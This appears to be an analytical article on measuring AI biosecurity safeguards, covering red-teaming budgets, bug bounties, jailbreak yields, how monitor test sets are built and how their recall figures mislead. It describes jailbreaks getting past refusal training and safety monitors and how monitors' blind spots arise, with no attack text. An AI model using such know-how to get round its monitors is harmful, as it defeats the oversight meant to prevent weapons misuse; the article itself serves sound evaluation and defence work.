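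More skilled attackers can also change the result of a campaign. In the bounty on Anthropic's two-stage system, no participant found a single jailbreak that got the system to answer all the questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find such universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. An hour of their work was evidently not equivalent to an hour of the average participant's.

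A developer can recruit people who have both skills or combine specialists in each. OpenAI did some of each when it tested access to GPT-5 through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that all 19 red-teamers had a PhD in a biological field. Half also had substantial experience of red-teaming OpenAI's models, and the other half had backgrounds in computational biology. They shared their discoveries in a Slack channel, so the less experienced attackers could use methods that the more experienced ones had found. The card doesn't report results separately for each half, which would have helped show how much each skill contributes.

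### What the 5,000 hours on GPT-5 covered

The same card reports that more than 400 external testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours red-teaming GPT-5. Besides biological risk, those hours covered the planning of violent attacks, general jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In one campaign, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement tested whether GPT-5 would help plan violence. The total therefore doesn't mean that biological risk received five times the effort behind the 309 conversations of April 2025.

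OpenAI gives hours for only part of the biological testing. The 19 biologists worked about 380 hours in total, and FAR.AI spent another 80 hours attacking the API. Together, that is less than a tenth of the 5,000 hours, even if the 5,000 include FAR.AI's work, which is unclear. The real share is higher because OpenAI ran two more biological campaigns without publishing their hours. In one, red-teamers judged GPT-5 safer than o3 in 60% of comparisons. In the other, they tried to score as high as possible on ten rubrics about biological weapons.

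The 380 hours are more informative than the 5,000 because the card also lists what they produced. Over ten days the 19 biologists submitted 46 potential jailbreaks, about one for every eight hours of work. Most contained at least some biological content that broke OpenAI's policy. OpenAI judged that only 3 contained specific, actionable information that would be practically useful for developing a weapon, and it says its monitor would have blocked those. The biologists therefore worked about 127 hours for each of these serious jailbreaks. At that rate, collecting several hundred would take tens of thousands of hours.

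### Small budgets

SecureBio's manual assessments were much shorter. Two of its virologists spent about 10 hours on ChatGPT agent in 2025, and the three PhDs who tested GPT-5.5 had little more than 7 hours each. That is too little time to establish that a safeguard is hard to break. But SecureBio wanted to know how willing GPT-5.5 was to help with high-risk questions and how far its dual-use knowledge extended, and a specialist can often learn something about both in an afternoon.

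The experts found that the model usually kept to general concepts when they asked for practical help, which SecureBio thinks would reduce its usefulness more for novices than for experienced scientists. They also found that giving a harmless-sounding reason for a request could sometimes weaken the model's refusals, and that some apparently safe answers still contained dual-use information. One clear example is enough to support a finding that something can happen, so it doesn't take many hours. The number of hours matters much more for a claim that something never happens.

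SecureBio's access to the models also affected how much it could learn in the time. For the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI switched off the API's biological content filters, but the model still had its refusal training. It refused so often in two experts' specialist fields that they had difficulty finding the limits of its knowledge. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only version, called "railfree". SecureBio's staff could therefore spend their time testing the model's knowledge, and they concluded that it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, although it still needed human judgement. SecureBio's summary doesn't give the number of hours, but the experts presumably learned more about the model's capabilities from an hour with the railfree version than from an hour with GPT-5.5.

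### What makes an hour worth more or less

An attacker learns faster if they can see why an attempt failed. An ordinary user sees only that the system has blocked an answer. The UK AI Security Institute could see inside the monitor for GPT-5, much as it could for ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI says this let the institute find weaknesses more easily than a malicious user could.

Feedback on successful attempts helps in a similar way. In the bounty described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once. This gave them an advantage over a real novice, who, as Anthropic points out, would lack the expertise to know whether an answer was good. Anthropic later also gave them sample questions with the matching rubrics, which it says made the red-teaming more efficient.

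Pay affects how people use their hours. Anthropic's first bounty paid out $95,000, or about $20 for each of the estimated 4,720 hours, but only successful reports earned money, so many participants probably earned little or nothing. Because an answer with half the detail earned the full reward, nobody had a financial reason to look for a better one. For the last two systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic raised the maximum to $35,000, added a 5% bonus for each especially detailed answer, and moved money from narrow attacks to universal ones. These changes should have made universal jailbreaks more likely to turn up, but they may also have discouraged people from reporting partial successes. If so, a drop in reports would not mean that the system had improved.

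Red-teamers can usually keep going after the system catches them, whereas a real attacker may lose their account. Gray Swan, a company that hosts red-teaming competitions, had participants attack GPT-5 on ten biological-weapons rubrics, and the system blocked them once every four messages on average. An attacker who triggered blocks that often on the public service would risk a ban and might have to start again with a new account. Campaigns that ignore bans therefore overstate, perhaps greatly, how much a real attacker could do in an hour, which is a reasonable way to err when testing a safeguard.

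Fatigue, by contrast, probably makes the tenth hour in a row less useful than the first. The biologists who tested GPT-5 averaged 20 hours each over ten days, which is a comfortable pace, but the total would be the same if they had worked those 20 hours in one weekend.

Some hours of a campaign produce more than others, even if no one gets tired. Returns often fall because testers find the easy failures first and then keep finding variations of them. Gray Swan's participants submitted 277 successful reports, but OpenAI sorted these into 6 distinct kinds of jailbreak. Returns can also jump when someone who has failed for days finds a method that works on most of the questions. If the testers share their discoveries, everyone's next hour becomes more productive.

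These jumps make it risky to add up the hours of many people. The 183 active participants in Anthropic's first bounty averaged about 26 hours each, if they did nearly all the work. The person who broke the second system in the successor paper reported needing 100 hours. If an attack takes one person 100 hours of accumulated experience, 183 people who each stop after 26 hours may never find it, even though their total is far higher. The patient attacker in OpenAI's threat model could put in about 160 hours in a month of full-time work. It would help if developers published the longest time any one tester spent on a system, as well as the total.

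Some of the searching no longer uses human hours. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours (measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip) on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, in addition to testing by people. This is about 80 years of continuous work for a single chip. GPU hours can't be converted into expert hours, so adding them together would make little sense. An automated search can try far more variations than a person, but it depends on an automated judgement of success, which caused problems in Anthropic's first bounty.

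The table below compares the main campaigns. "Not disclosed" means the developer or tester gives no figure in its published account of the campaign.

| Campaign | Hours | People | Access | Target | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini test, April 2025 | About 1,000 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unsafe biological conversations | 309 flagged conversations |
| First bounty, *Constitutional Classifiers* | 4,720 (3,242 to 7,417), estimated | 183 active | Strict prototype; feedback and one retry | One method for ten CBRN questions | 113 reports; no universal jailbreak |
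| Production system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* | 1,736, estimated | Not disclosed | Safeguards on; sample questions and rubrics | One method for eight CBRN questions | One high-risk finding; no universal jailbreak |
| All external red-teaming of GPT-5, OpenAI | Over 5,000 | Over 400 | Varied by campaign | Violence, jailbreaks, prompt injection and biology | No combined figure disclosed |
| Biologists testing the GPT-5 API, OpenAI | About 380 | 19 | API; shared Slack channel | Jailbreaks that give useful biological help | 46 reports, 3 judged practically useful |
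| FAR.AI on GPT-5, OpenAI | 80 | Not disclosed | API | A jailbreak that evades every safeguard | Partial weaknesses; one possible full bypass with much poorer answers |
| Gray Swan on GPT-5, OpenAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Gray Swan's platform | Ten biological-weapons rubrics | 277 reports from 28,367 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 manual assessment, SecureBio | About 22 | 3 | Content filters off; refusal training on | Willingness and dual-use knowledge | Written findings; no count of unsafe conversations |
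| GPT-5.6 Sol manual assessment, SecureBio | Not given in the summary | Not given in the summary | Railfree version | Responses to dual-use questions | Written findings |

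## How flagged conversations become a test set

After a red-teaming campaign, the developer can correct the failures testers found and also keep the transcripts as a fixed test for later safeguards. The score on such a test depends heavily on how the developer collected the conversations, and OpenAI alone has done this in at least six ways since April 2025.

### The o3 and o4-mini test, step by step

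OpenAI describes the test in four sentences of the system card of 16 April 2025. (On the web copy of the card, OpenAI gives the date as 1 March 2024, which is more than a year too early.)

Red-teamers first spent about 1,000 hours trying to get dangerous biological help and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe, roughly one for every three hours of work. OpenAI then ran its new monitor over the recordings. In a replay of this kind, nobody types anything and no model writes a new answer. The monitor reads the recorded conversation as it would have read a live one, and a rule that OpenAI calls its "blocking logic" turns the monitor's judgement into a decision to show or withhold the answer. A conversation that the system would have blocked counts as caught, and any other counts as a miss. There were 4 misses, so

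$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{unsafe conversations caught}}{\text{all unsafe conversations in the set}} = \frac{309 - 4}{309} \approx 98.7\%.$$

Engineers can easily replay the recorded conversations after every change to the monitor, without exposing anyone new to dangerous answers. Replay also allows a fair comparison between two monitors, because both process the same text. If one misses 4 conversations and the other misses 2, an engineer can open the transcripts and see what made the difference. The main drawback is that a recorded attacker cannot respond to a block, as OpenAI acknowledges.

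A smaller problem is deciding what counts as a catch in a long conversation. Suppose the model gives the dangerous information in its eighth answer, but the monitor doesn't block anything until the twelfth. If one block anywhere is enough, this counts as a catch, even though the user has already read the dangerous information. A stricter count would require a label for every answer, and OpenAI doesn't say which kind of count it used.

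Replay also can't test whether a new model would refuse. A monitor judges text that is already written, but a new model would write different answers, so the developer has to send it the attacker's prompts and grade its answers. That works well for single prompts. In a longer exchange, the attacker's third message was a reply to the old model's second answer, and it may not make sense after the new model's. This is why test sets for models tend to contain prompts, while those for monitors tend to contain finished exchanges.

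### Two misreadings

OpenAI writes in the card that it evaluated the monitor on the output of 1,000 hours of red-teaming, and does not mention training on it. If the monitor had been trained on the 309 conversations, its 98.7% recall on them would mean very little, since a system should do well on examples it has already learned from.

The 98.7% figure is how often a separate system would have stepped in after the model had failed, not how often o3 and o4-mini refused dangerous requests. Each of the 309 conversations entered the set because a red-teamer judged that the model had failed to behave safely, so the models' own rate of safe behaviour on this set is close to zero. Their refusals are mostly in the conversations that nobody flagged, and OpenAI doesn't report how many conversations went unflagged.

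### What OpenAI did not disclose

Several other facts that would affect the interpretation of the result are missing from the card.

| Not disclosed | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who the red-teamers were | Skilled attackers find failures that a monitor may be less likely to recognise, and biologists notice dangerous answers that others overlook |
| Which model they attacked, and with which safeguards on | If an earlier monitor was running, the set contains mostly attacks that this monitor let through |
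| Whether anyone checked the flags | Some of the 309 may have been harmless, and the monitor would then get a "miss" for a correct decision |
| How many conversations nobody flagged | Without this number there is no failure rate for the models |
| How many of the 309 came from one person or one method | A few tricks with many variations would make the set look more varied than it is |
| Whether OpenAI had tuned the monitor on similar data | The monitor might do worse on attacks of a new kind |
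| How often the monitor blocks harmless conversations | High recall is easy for a monitor that blocks too much |

Repetition in the test set could hide much lower recall on less common attacks. Red-teamers tend to reuse what works, and in Gray Swan's later campaign on GPT-5, 277 successful reports used just 6 kinds of jailbreak. Suppose, for illustration, that 250 of the 309 conversations used one trick and the monitor caught all of them. All 4 misses would then be among the other 59, and recall on those would be 55 out of 59, or 93%. If the trick accounted for 290 conversations instead, recall on the rest would be 15 out of 19, or 79%. Overall recall would be 98.7% in both cases.

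A more basic gap is that the test did not measure false alarms. A monitor that blocked every conversation would score 100% on any baseline set, because such a set contains only conversations that the monitor should block. There is no reason to think OpenAI's monitor behaved anything like that, but the published test could not have ruled it out. Measuring false alarms requires safe conversations, and those that the red-teamers left unflagged would have been a good source because many were probably close to being unsafe. Someone would first have had to check that they were safe.

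OpenAI has since published a test of a different safeguard that measures both missed violations and false alarms. In September 2026 it launched "dots", always-on agents that handle a user's recurring work, with a reviewer model that can reject an agent's actions. To measure recall, OpenAI took real records of its employees' agents and made small edits that turned an allowed action into a forbidden one, for instance by deleting the words in which the user gave permission. It made 30 of these for each of six kinds of harm. It then replayed 5,000 unedited employee requests to see how often the reviewer rejected ordinary work. Although the test did not involve biology, the same design would suit a biological monitor. A developer could take a safe conversation about a virus and have an expert change only the detail that would make it unsafe, which would also show whether the monitor reacts to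 that detail or just to the topic.

### Four test sets for ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI reported results for ChatGPT agent on four sets, and it filled each of them differently.

Two of the sets tested the model's training without the monitor. On the red-teamers' prompts already mentioned, ChatGPT agent responded safely 87.9% of the time and o4-mini 77.9%. The other set was a heavily filtered group of prompts resembling real users' traffic, mainly dual-use and weaponization questions. On these, ChatGPT agent responded safely 96.9% of the time and o4-mini 90.5%.

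ChatGPT agent therefore failed about four times as often on the red-teamers' prompts (12.1%) as on the production-like ones (3.1%). Both rates depend on how the prompts were chosen. Most people who ask ChatGPT a dual-use question presumably have an honest reason and ask it directly, so prompts modelled on their traffic contain little elaborate deception. Red-team prompts are biased the other way, because the red-teamers were trying to make the model fail. Even the 3.1% would greatly overstate how often an ordinary user gets an unsafe answer, because the filter had already removed nearly all the harmless traffic.

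The newer model's measured improvement also differed between the two sets. From o4-mini to ChatGPT agent, unsafe responses fell by about two-thirds on the production-like prompts but by less than half on the red-teamers' prompts. The better training seems to have helped more with the questions people normally ask than with deliberate attacks.

The red-teamers in this comparison had been attacking an early version of ChatGPT agent, so their prompts targeted its weaknesses rather than o4-mini's. This should have lowered ChatGPT agent's score relative to o4-mini's, yet it still scored ten points higher. But OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the prompts were used to train ChatGPT agent before launch, and training on them would have raised its score.

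A third set tested the fast classifier that decides whether a conversation concerns biology at all. OpenAI used a mix of prompts and answers representing production traffic, with "synthetic" labels, which usually means that another model supplied them. It set the threshold for at least 95% recall and got 96.0%, with 73.7% precision. Synthetic labels make it easy to build a large set, but ordinary traffic contains very few dangerous conversations, and probably even fewer in which someone is hiding the topic, so the 96.0% mostly measures how well the classifier recognises everyday biology.

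The test set for the monitor itself was deliberately hard. It included successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual-use content. The monitor's recall on this set was 83.8% and its precision was 64.7%, so about 35 of every 100 exchanges it flagged were acceptable. OpenAI says it accepted more false alarms to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible.

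### Why 98.7% and 83.8% cannot be ranked

The two recall figures don't show that OpenAI's biological monitor got much worse between April and July 2025, and it may well have improved.

The April conversations were included because they had got past the model, and many of them may have been obvious to a second reader. The July set included jailbreaks that had got past a monitor, so the earlier monitor's recall on those jailbreaks would have been about zero, however good it was in general.

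If OpenAI had improved its April monitor so that it still caught the same 305 conversations and also caught 3 of the 4 it had missed, recall on the full set would have risen from 98.7% to 99.7%. On a test made up only of the 4 earlier misses, the improved monitor would have scored 75%. A reader who saw only "98.7%, then 75%" would think the monitor had become worse, although it caught 3 more conversations than before.

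The labelling also differed. In April, red-teamers flagged whole conversations, and OpenAI doesn't mention any check of those flags. In July, biology experts labelled every example, including the borderline ones. If a monitor passes a borderline answer that an expert labelled unsafe, that counts as a miss, even though the answer may not be very dangerous. The product was different too. ChatGPT agent combines a remote visual browser, a terminal and connections to outside sources such as a user's Google Drive, so its monitor probably has to process more kinds of text.

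Finding out which monitor was better would require running both on both sets. OpenAI could do this quickly if it still has the April monitor, but it has not published such a comparison.

### Prompts written by other models

Hiring biologists to fill a test set is slow and expensive. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used attacker models, such as one it calls GPT-Red, to write prompts meant to jailbreak GPT models. It kept a fixed set of these prompts for each of several kinds of risk and measured how often each model refused to give unsafe help. The results for biology are below, with 95% confidence intervals (a measure of the uncertainty due to chance) in brackets.

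| Model | Biology, high risk | Biology, severe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 11.5% (8.3–14.9) | 12.1% (8.8–15.5) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8% (3.6–8.1) | 10.3% (7.4–13.5) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3% (95.6–98.7) | 98.2% (96.8–99.5) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8% (81.8–88.9) | 81.3% (77.0–84.9) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8% (69.1–77.9) | 73.0% (68.3–77.2) |

These models ran without a monitor or other production safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, scored only 5.8%. OpenAI explains that low scores are expected for the older models because the attackers designed the prompts to get past earlier models. A model will score low on a set that consists largely of its own known failures.

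Another test in the same card shows how much this selection matters. On OpenAI's ordinary biology refusal test, also without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the severe prompts and 91.1% of the dual-use ones. The same model scored about 10% on the other set of "severe" biology prompts. Both scores can be correct, but a reader who doesn't know how OpenAI chose the prompts could use them to support opposite conclusions about the model's safety.

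For the same reason, the jump from 5.8% to 97.3% overstates the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Any new model would score somewhat higher because the attackers had optimised their prompts against its predecessors. A fairer comparison would have the attackers spend equal effort on each model and then exchange prompts. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than the older GPT-5.5 Thinking, but perhaps only because more of the prompts targeted it.

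Still, selection can't explain everything, because GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Astra all faced the same prompts and Astra did much better than the other two. Nor did Astra simply refuse everything. On the refusal test, it avoided an unnecessary refusal on 97.8% of harmless biology prompts, compared with 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those prompts are realistic, that is a small increase in unnecessary refusals for so large a gain. But Astra might more often refuse an honest researcher whose question happens to look like a jailbreak, and a test on plainly worded harmless prompts wouldn't detect this.

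OpenAI also took a precaution that the April 2025 card doesn't mention. In each set, half of the prompts came from a "held-out" attacker, one that had produced none of Astra's training data. If Astra had learned only to recognise the habits of the attackers it trained against, it should have done badly on this half.

An automated judge decides which attacks succeeded, so a test set built this way may leave out answers that look unremarkable but in which a virologist would have noticed the one detail a beginner lacks.

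### Sets planned from a map of threat tasks

Sets of flagged conversations and attacker-written prompts are both limited to what someone happened to find. If all the red-teamers were virologists, the set may have hundreds of conversations about viruses and none about bacteria, so a monitor that can't detect unsafe conversations about bacteria could still get a perfect score.

The alternative is to decide first what the set should cover. The developer lists the tasks that an attacker would have to complete, from planning to release, and experts write questions for each one. The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework derives its questions this way, from a structured list of threat tasks. A developer using such a benchmark can report a separate score for each part of the list and see which parts have too few questions.

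OpenAI has a map that could serve this purpose. For its threat model, it worked out with outside experts how different attackers might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, and listed dozens of tactics across the stages. It marked a step as "critical" if failing at it would seriously slow or deter an attacker, several types of attacker would need it, and AI would play a central part in it. The rubrics for ChatGPT agent came from this work. Because the red-teamers chose among them, the number of conversations on each route to a weapon probably reflected their interests and expertise as much as the route's danger. Assigning hours to rubrics in advance would have given more even coverage.

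Red-teaming tends to find failures that planned benchmarks miss. Experts usually write benchmark questions plainly, and models have become good at refusing plain questions. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific planned a long written test around the stages of creating a threat, and the launch versions of o3 and o4-mini refused every question on operational planning. Yet the same system card reports 309 unsafe conversations from people who were free to ask in any way they liked. A planned set also has the blind spots of the people who planned it. If they overlooked a route to a weapon, no question will test it, and readers won't be able to tell from the scores that it is missing.

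It seems sensible to combine the two, using a map to decide which tasks to cover and red-teamers to find wordings that work for each. The table below shows what each approach tends to include and leave out.

| How the developer fills the set | What it favours | What it tends to leave out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that red-teamers flag | Attacks that got past the model and that a person noticed | Topics and methods nobody tried | o3 and o4-mini monitor: recall 98.7% |
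| Prompts from red-teamers | Skilled attempts to deceive the model | Ordinary wording | ChatGPT agent, model alone: 87.9% safe |
| Filtered production-like prompts | What people already ask | Rare and determined attackers | ChatGPT agent, model alone: 96.9% safe |
| Production mix with synthetic labels | Typical conversations | Dangerous conversations in any number | ChatGPT agent topic classifier: recall 96.0% |
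| Earlier misses and borderline cases | Known weaknesses and hard judgements | Easy cases | ChatGPT agent monitor: recall 83.8% |
| Prompts from attacker models | Attacks that automated search can find | Successes that only an expert would recognise | Astra, model alone: 97.3% and 98.2% safe |
| Questions planned from a task map | Even coverage of known tasks | Inventive wording and routes missing from the map | OpenAI's long written questions: launch models refused all operational planning |

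### How a test set ages

A test set is most informative the first time a developer uses it. After that, the developer knows which conversations the safeguard missed and will want to fix those misses. Suppose OpenAI's engineers had read the 4 misses from April and adjusted the monitor until it caught them. The monitor would catch all 309 conversations in the next replay, but that would be little evidence that it could catch a new kind of conversation.

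At this point the set has become a regression test, which checks that old faults have not returned. These tests are useful because a change that fixes one weakness can reopen another, and attacks that work on one product often work on others. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks in rounds of testing that began with o3 and an earlier set of safeguards, and that all seven could be reproduced on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI ran regression tests on Astra with jailbreaks from previous testing periods. A perfect score on such a test is the minimum to expect, and a developer would mislead people by presenting it as a measure of general robustness.

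Leakage, a related problem, occurs when test cases, or very similar ones, get into the data used to train or tune the safeguard. For example, under OpenAI's procedure for jailbreaks discovered after launch, a team confirms that the attack works, patches the automated systems, updates the safety tests and considers whether the model needs retraining. Each step is reasonable, but together they can put the same attack in both the training data and the test.

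A little algebra shows how much this could inflate a score. Let $s$ be the share of test cases that resemble the training data, $r_{\text{seen}}$ the recall on those cases, and $r_{\text{new}}$ the recall on the others. The published recall is then

$$R = s\,r_{\text{seen}} + (1 - s)\,r_{\text{new}}.$$

Because $r_{\text{seen}}$ cannot be more than 1, the recall on new cases must be at least

$$r_{\text{new}} \ge \frac{R - s}{1 - s}.$$

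In the April test, $R$ was 98.7%. If half of the conversations resembled the monitor's training data, recall on the other half was at least 97.4%. If 90% did, recall on the rest could be as low as about 87%, since all 4 misses could be among the 31 or so unfamiliar conversations. If nearly all did, the result guarantees nothing about new attacks. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the conversations resembled the training data, or whether any did.

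The same calculation is more reassuring for Astra, because the share is known. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that was used in training, or at least not held out of it, so $s$ is at most 0.5. Even if Astra refused all of those, it must have refused at least 94.6% of the held-out attacker's high-risk biology prompts and 96.4% of the severe ones. Leakage from the training attackers can therefore account for only a few points of the score. The calculation doesn't rule out that the held-out attacker produces much the same attacks as the others, in which case its prompts would not really be new.

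This is why developers should hold out whole methods or attackers rather than a random selection of conversations. If a red-teamer used one jailbreak in 40 conversations and the developer put 20 in training and 20 in the test, no transcript would appear in both, but the monitor would already have been trained on that jailbreak. The simplest way to hold out attackers is to reserve everything that certain red-teamers produce for the test, although this fails if red-teamers share their discoveries, as the biologists who attacked GPT-5 did.

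Even if a test set hasn't leaked, it can become too easy as models improve. ChatGPT agent scored a perfect 1.000 on requests about non-violent crime in OpenAI's older standard safety test, but 0.826 on the same category in a newer test built from harder, longer conversations. OpenAI said that the older test no longer gave a useful signal and that it planned to stop publishing it.

Finally, the labels can go out of date when a developer changes its policy. Conversations once left out of the baseline set may belong in it under a stricter policy, and if the policy is loosened, the test will penalise a monitor for letting through content that is now allowed. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, and that readers should generally not compare scores across system cards unless OpenAI has rerun the older models. The 309 conversations would need relabelling to be a fair test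 of a monitor today.

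## What a recall figure says and how far it can be trusted

OpenAI published the 98.7% recall without a margin of error. In the same system card, it gives 95% confidence intervals for its capability tests and warns that these can be too narrow when a dataset is very small or a model nearly always passes or fails. A margin matters for the recall too, because the monitor caught nearly everything. Readers can calculate one from OpenAI's counts, but only by making assumptions about the 309 conversations that nobody outside the company can check.

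### Recall, precision and the false-positive rate

Recall, the share of unsafe conversations that a monitor catches, takes no account of false alarms, in which it flags a safe one. Two other measures do. Let $TP$ be the number of unsafe conversations it flags, $FP$ the number of safe ones it flags, and $TN$ the number of safe ones it lets through. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}.$$

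Precision is the share of the monitor's flags that are correct, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe conversations that it flags. OpenAI's April test included no safe conversations, so it could not measure either of them.

*A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) reports a recall of 60%, a precision of 90% and a false-positive rate of 6.7% for a set of guardrails at a middle level of strictness. The strictest level resisted jailbreaks better but raised more false alarms.

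### The margin of error on 4 misses

Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor's true miss rate were 5%. It would then miss about 15 conversations in 309 on average, and a run with only 4 misses or fewer would happen less than once in a thousand tries. So 5% is hard to reconcile with the result. The exact method of Clopper and Pearson applies this reasoning to every possible miss rate. The upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which 4 or fewer misses would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which 4 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time:

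$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{309}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{309-k}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=4}^{309}\binom{309}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{309-k}=0.025.$$

Solving these gives a 95% interval for the miss rate of about 0.35% to 3.3%, or recall between 96.7% and 99.65%. OpenAI doesn't report an interval, so this one is an illustration based on its counts. The monitor might let through as few as one unsafe conversation in 280 or as many as one in 30. Both rates are good for a single safeguard, but one is nearly ten times the other.

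The same card shows how wide the margin can be in a small set. On requests for extremist propaganda, o4-mini scored 0.93 and o3 scored 1. OpenAI notes that the category has only 30 prompts, of which o4-mini correctly refused 28. The exact interval for 28 out of 30 runs from 78% to 99%, so the gap between the two models could easily be chance.

Comparing two monitors on the same conversations is easier, but 4 misses leave little room to show an improvement. If OpenAI built a new monitor that caught all 309, the two monitors would differ on 4 conversations, all in favour of the new one. If the monitors were equally good, a split this lopsided would still happen one time in eight, the same chance as four coin tosses all landing the same way. To meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, the monitors would have to differ on at least 6 conversations, all in favour of the new one.

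All of this assumes that the 309 conversations are independent random draws from one fixed population of unsafe conversations, but red-teamers try something, see what happens and then try a variation.

### When many conversations are really one

Conversations that repeat one trick contain less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size,

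$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of conversations, $m$ is the number in each group of similar ones, and $\rho$ measures how far the monitor's results agree within a group. If $\rho$ is 0, similar conversations are as informative as unrelated ones. If it is 1, the monitor always catches the whole group or misses the whole group.

If, in an invented example, the conversations come in groups of 5 with $\rho = 0.5$, the denominator is 3 and the 309 conversations count as about 103 independent ones. With the same miss rate of 1.3%, the interval runs from about 0.3% to nearly 6%. This interval uses Wilson's method because the exact method needs a whole number of misses, and 4 divided by 3 isn't one. Wilson's method also gives an upper limit of 3.3% for the full 309, so clustering accounts for nearly all of the increase.

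Weidener and colleagues estimate that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for models reached through Anthropic's service as for the others. The 95% interval around that estimate was 14.6 to 30.3 when they allowed for similarity between responses to the same prompt, but 5.7 to 77.6 when they used the same data and allowed for similarity between responses from the same model. The thousands of responses came from only 19 models, four of them Anthropic's, and the number of models matters more than the number of responses for a claim about providers.

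Repeating prompts doesn't solve this. If a developer runs each of 300 prompts ten times, the 3,000 responses give a better idea of how consistently the model treats those prompts, but there are still only 300 prompts. OpenAI similarly warns that its own intervals capture the randomness in a model's repeated attempts at the same problems but leave out some of the variation between problems.

### How much testing a very low miss rate needs

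A perfect score has a margin of error too. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which is known as the rule of three. With zero misses in $n$ cases, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about $3/n$. Had OpenAI's monitor caught all 309 conversations, the most anyone could have claimed is a miss rate below about 1%.

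To show a miss rate below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 unsafe conversations with no misses. The o3 campaign took about 3.2 hours per flagged conversation, so at that pace testers would need about 9,700 hours, nearly ten times the original effort. With one miss, the requirement would rise to about 4,700 conversations and 15,000 hours. Clustering would raise it further, by a factor of three in the example above. These figures are illustrative and probably too low, because testers find the easy failures first.

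As a model gets better at refusing, red-teamers find fewer failures per hour, so the set used to test the monitor grows more slowly. Each practically useful jailbreak of GPT-5 took 127 hours, so collecting 3,000 at that rate would take around 380,000 hours. Developers can instead test the monitor on answers from a helpful-only model, which are plentiful but lack the disguises an attacker needs to get past a model that refuses.

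### Attacks that nobody tried

Collecting more conversations reduces sampling error, which comes from having drawn these 309 conversations rather than another 309 like them, but it doesn't reduce coverage error, which arises when the set leaves out whole kinds of attack. The interval of 0.35% to 3.3% applies, at best, to the conversations the same red-teamers would have produced if they had continued in the same way, and no interval calculated from their conversations can account for methods none of them thought of.

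The blind spot that Marshall and colleagues found in BioTIER shows how large the problem can be. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly answered 22 of the 398 prompts that it should have refused (counting a prompt as answered if the model refused it in no more than 6 of 10 runs). Ten of those 22 belonged to one theme, which has only 12 prompts. If the experts had forgotten that theme, the model would have failed on 12 of 386 prompts, or 3.1%, with an upper limit of about 5%. Nothing in those results would have revealed its 83% failure rate on the forgotten theme.

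Developers can estimate some of what they have overlooked with a method ecologists use to count animals. An ecologist catches and marks some animals, releases them, and later catches a second batch. The share of marked animals in the second batch indicates what share of the population the first batch contained.

Two red teams can play the part of the two batches. In an invented example, team A finds 60 methods of attack, team B finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. Team A had therefore already found 30 of team B's 50, or 60%. If A also found 60% of all the methods that exist, the total is

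$$\hat{N} = \frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100.$$

Together the teams found 80 different methods (60 + 50 − 30), which leaves about 20 that neither found. From chance alone, the total could be anywhere from about 84 to 115.

This estimate is usually too low, because some methods are much harder to find than others. Suppose each team has an 80% chance of finding each of 50 easy methods and a 10% chance of finding each of 100 hard ones. Each team finds about 50 methods, and about 33 of these are found by both, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of 76, when the true total is 150. Together the teams have found about 67 methods, so the estimate implies that about 9 remain, when 83 do. Two teams' findings can overlap heavily because both found the easy methods, even when most of the hard ones remain unfound.

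Contact between the teams lowers the estimate still further, because a discovery that one team shares with the other counts as found by both. A difference in specialities raises it, because a virologist and a toxin expert may find few of the same attacks even if each has searched thoroughly. Someone also has to decide when two attacks count as the same method.

With only one team, a developer can count the methods that appear exactly once. The Good-Turing rule divides that count by the number of conversations to estimate the chance that the next conversation will use a new method. If 15 of the 309 conversations each used a method that appears nowhere else in the set, the estimate would be about 5%. OpenAI could calculate this in an afternoon from transcripts it already has, and the result would be more useful than reporting the 98.7% to another decimal place. The estimate applies only to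 further conversations by the same people, and an attacker with different training may start with other methods.

### What wrong labels do to the score

Recall is also calculated as if every conversation were labeled correctly. Labeling errors can raise or lower it, depending on which conversations they affect. The first row below is OpenAI's result, and the rest are invented variations on it.

| What is true of the labels | Calculation | Recall |
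|---|---|---|
| All 309 labels are right | 305 / 309 | 98.7% |
| 2 of the 4 misses were harmless | 305 / 307 | 99.3% |
| 100 of the 305 catches were harmless | 205 / 209 | 98.1% |
| Red-teamers overlooked 30 unsafe conversations, and the monitor catches half of them | 320 / 339 | 94.4% |
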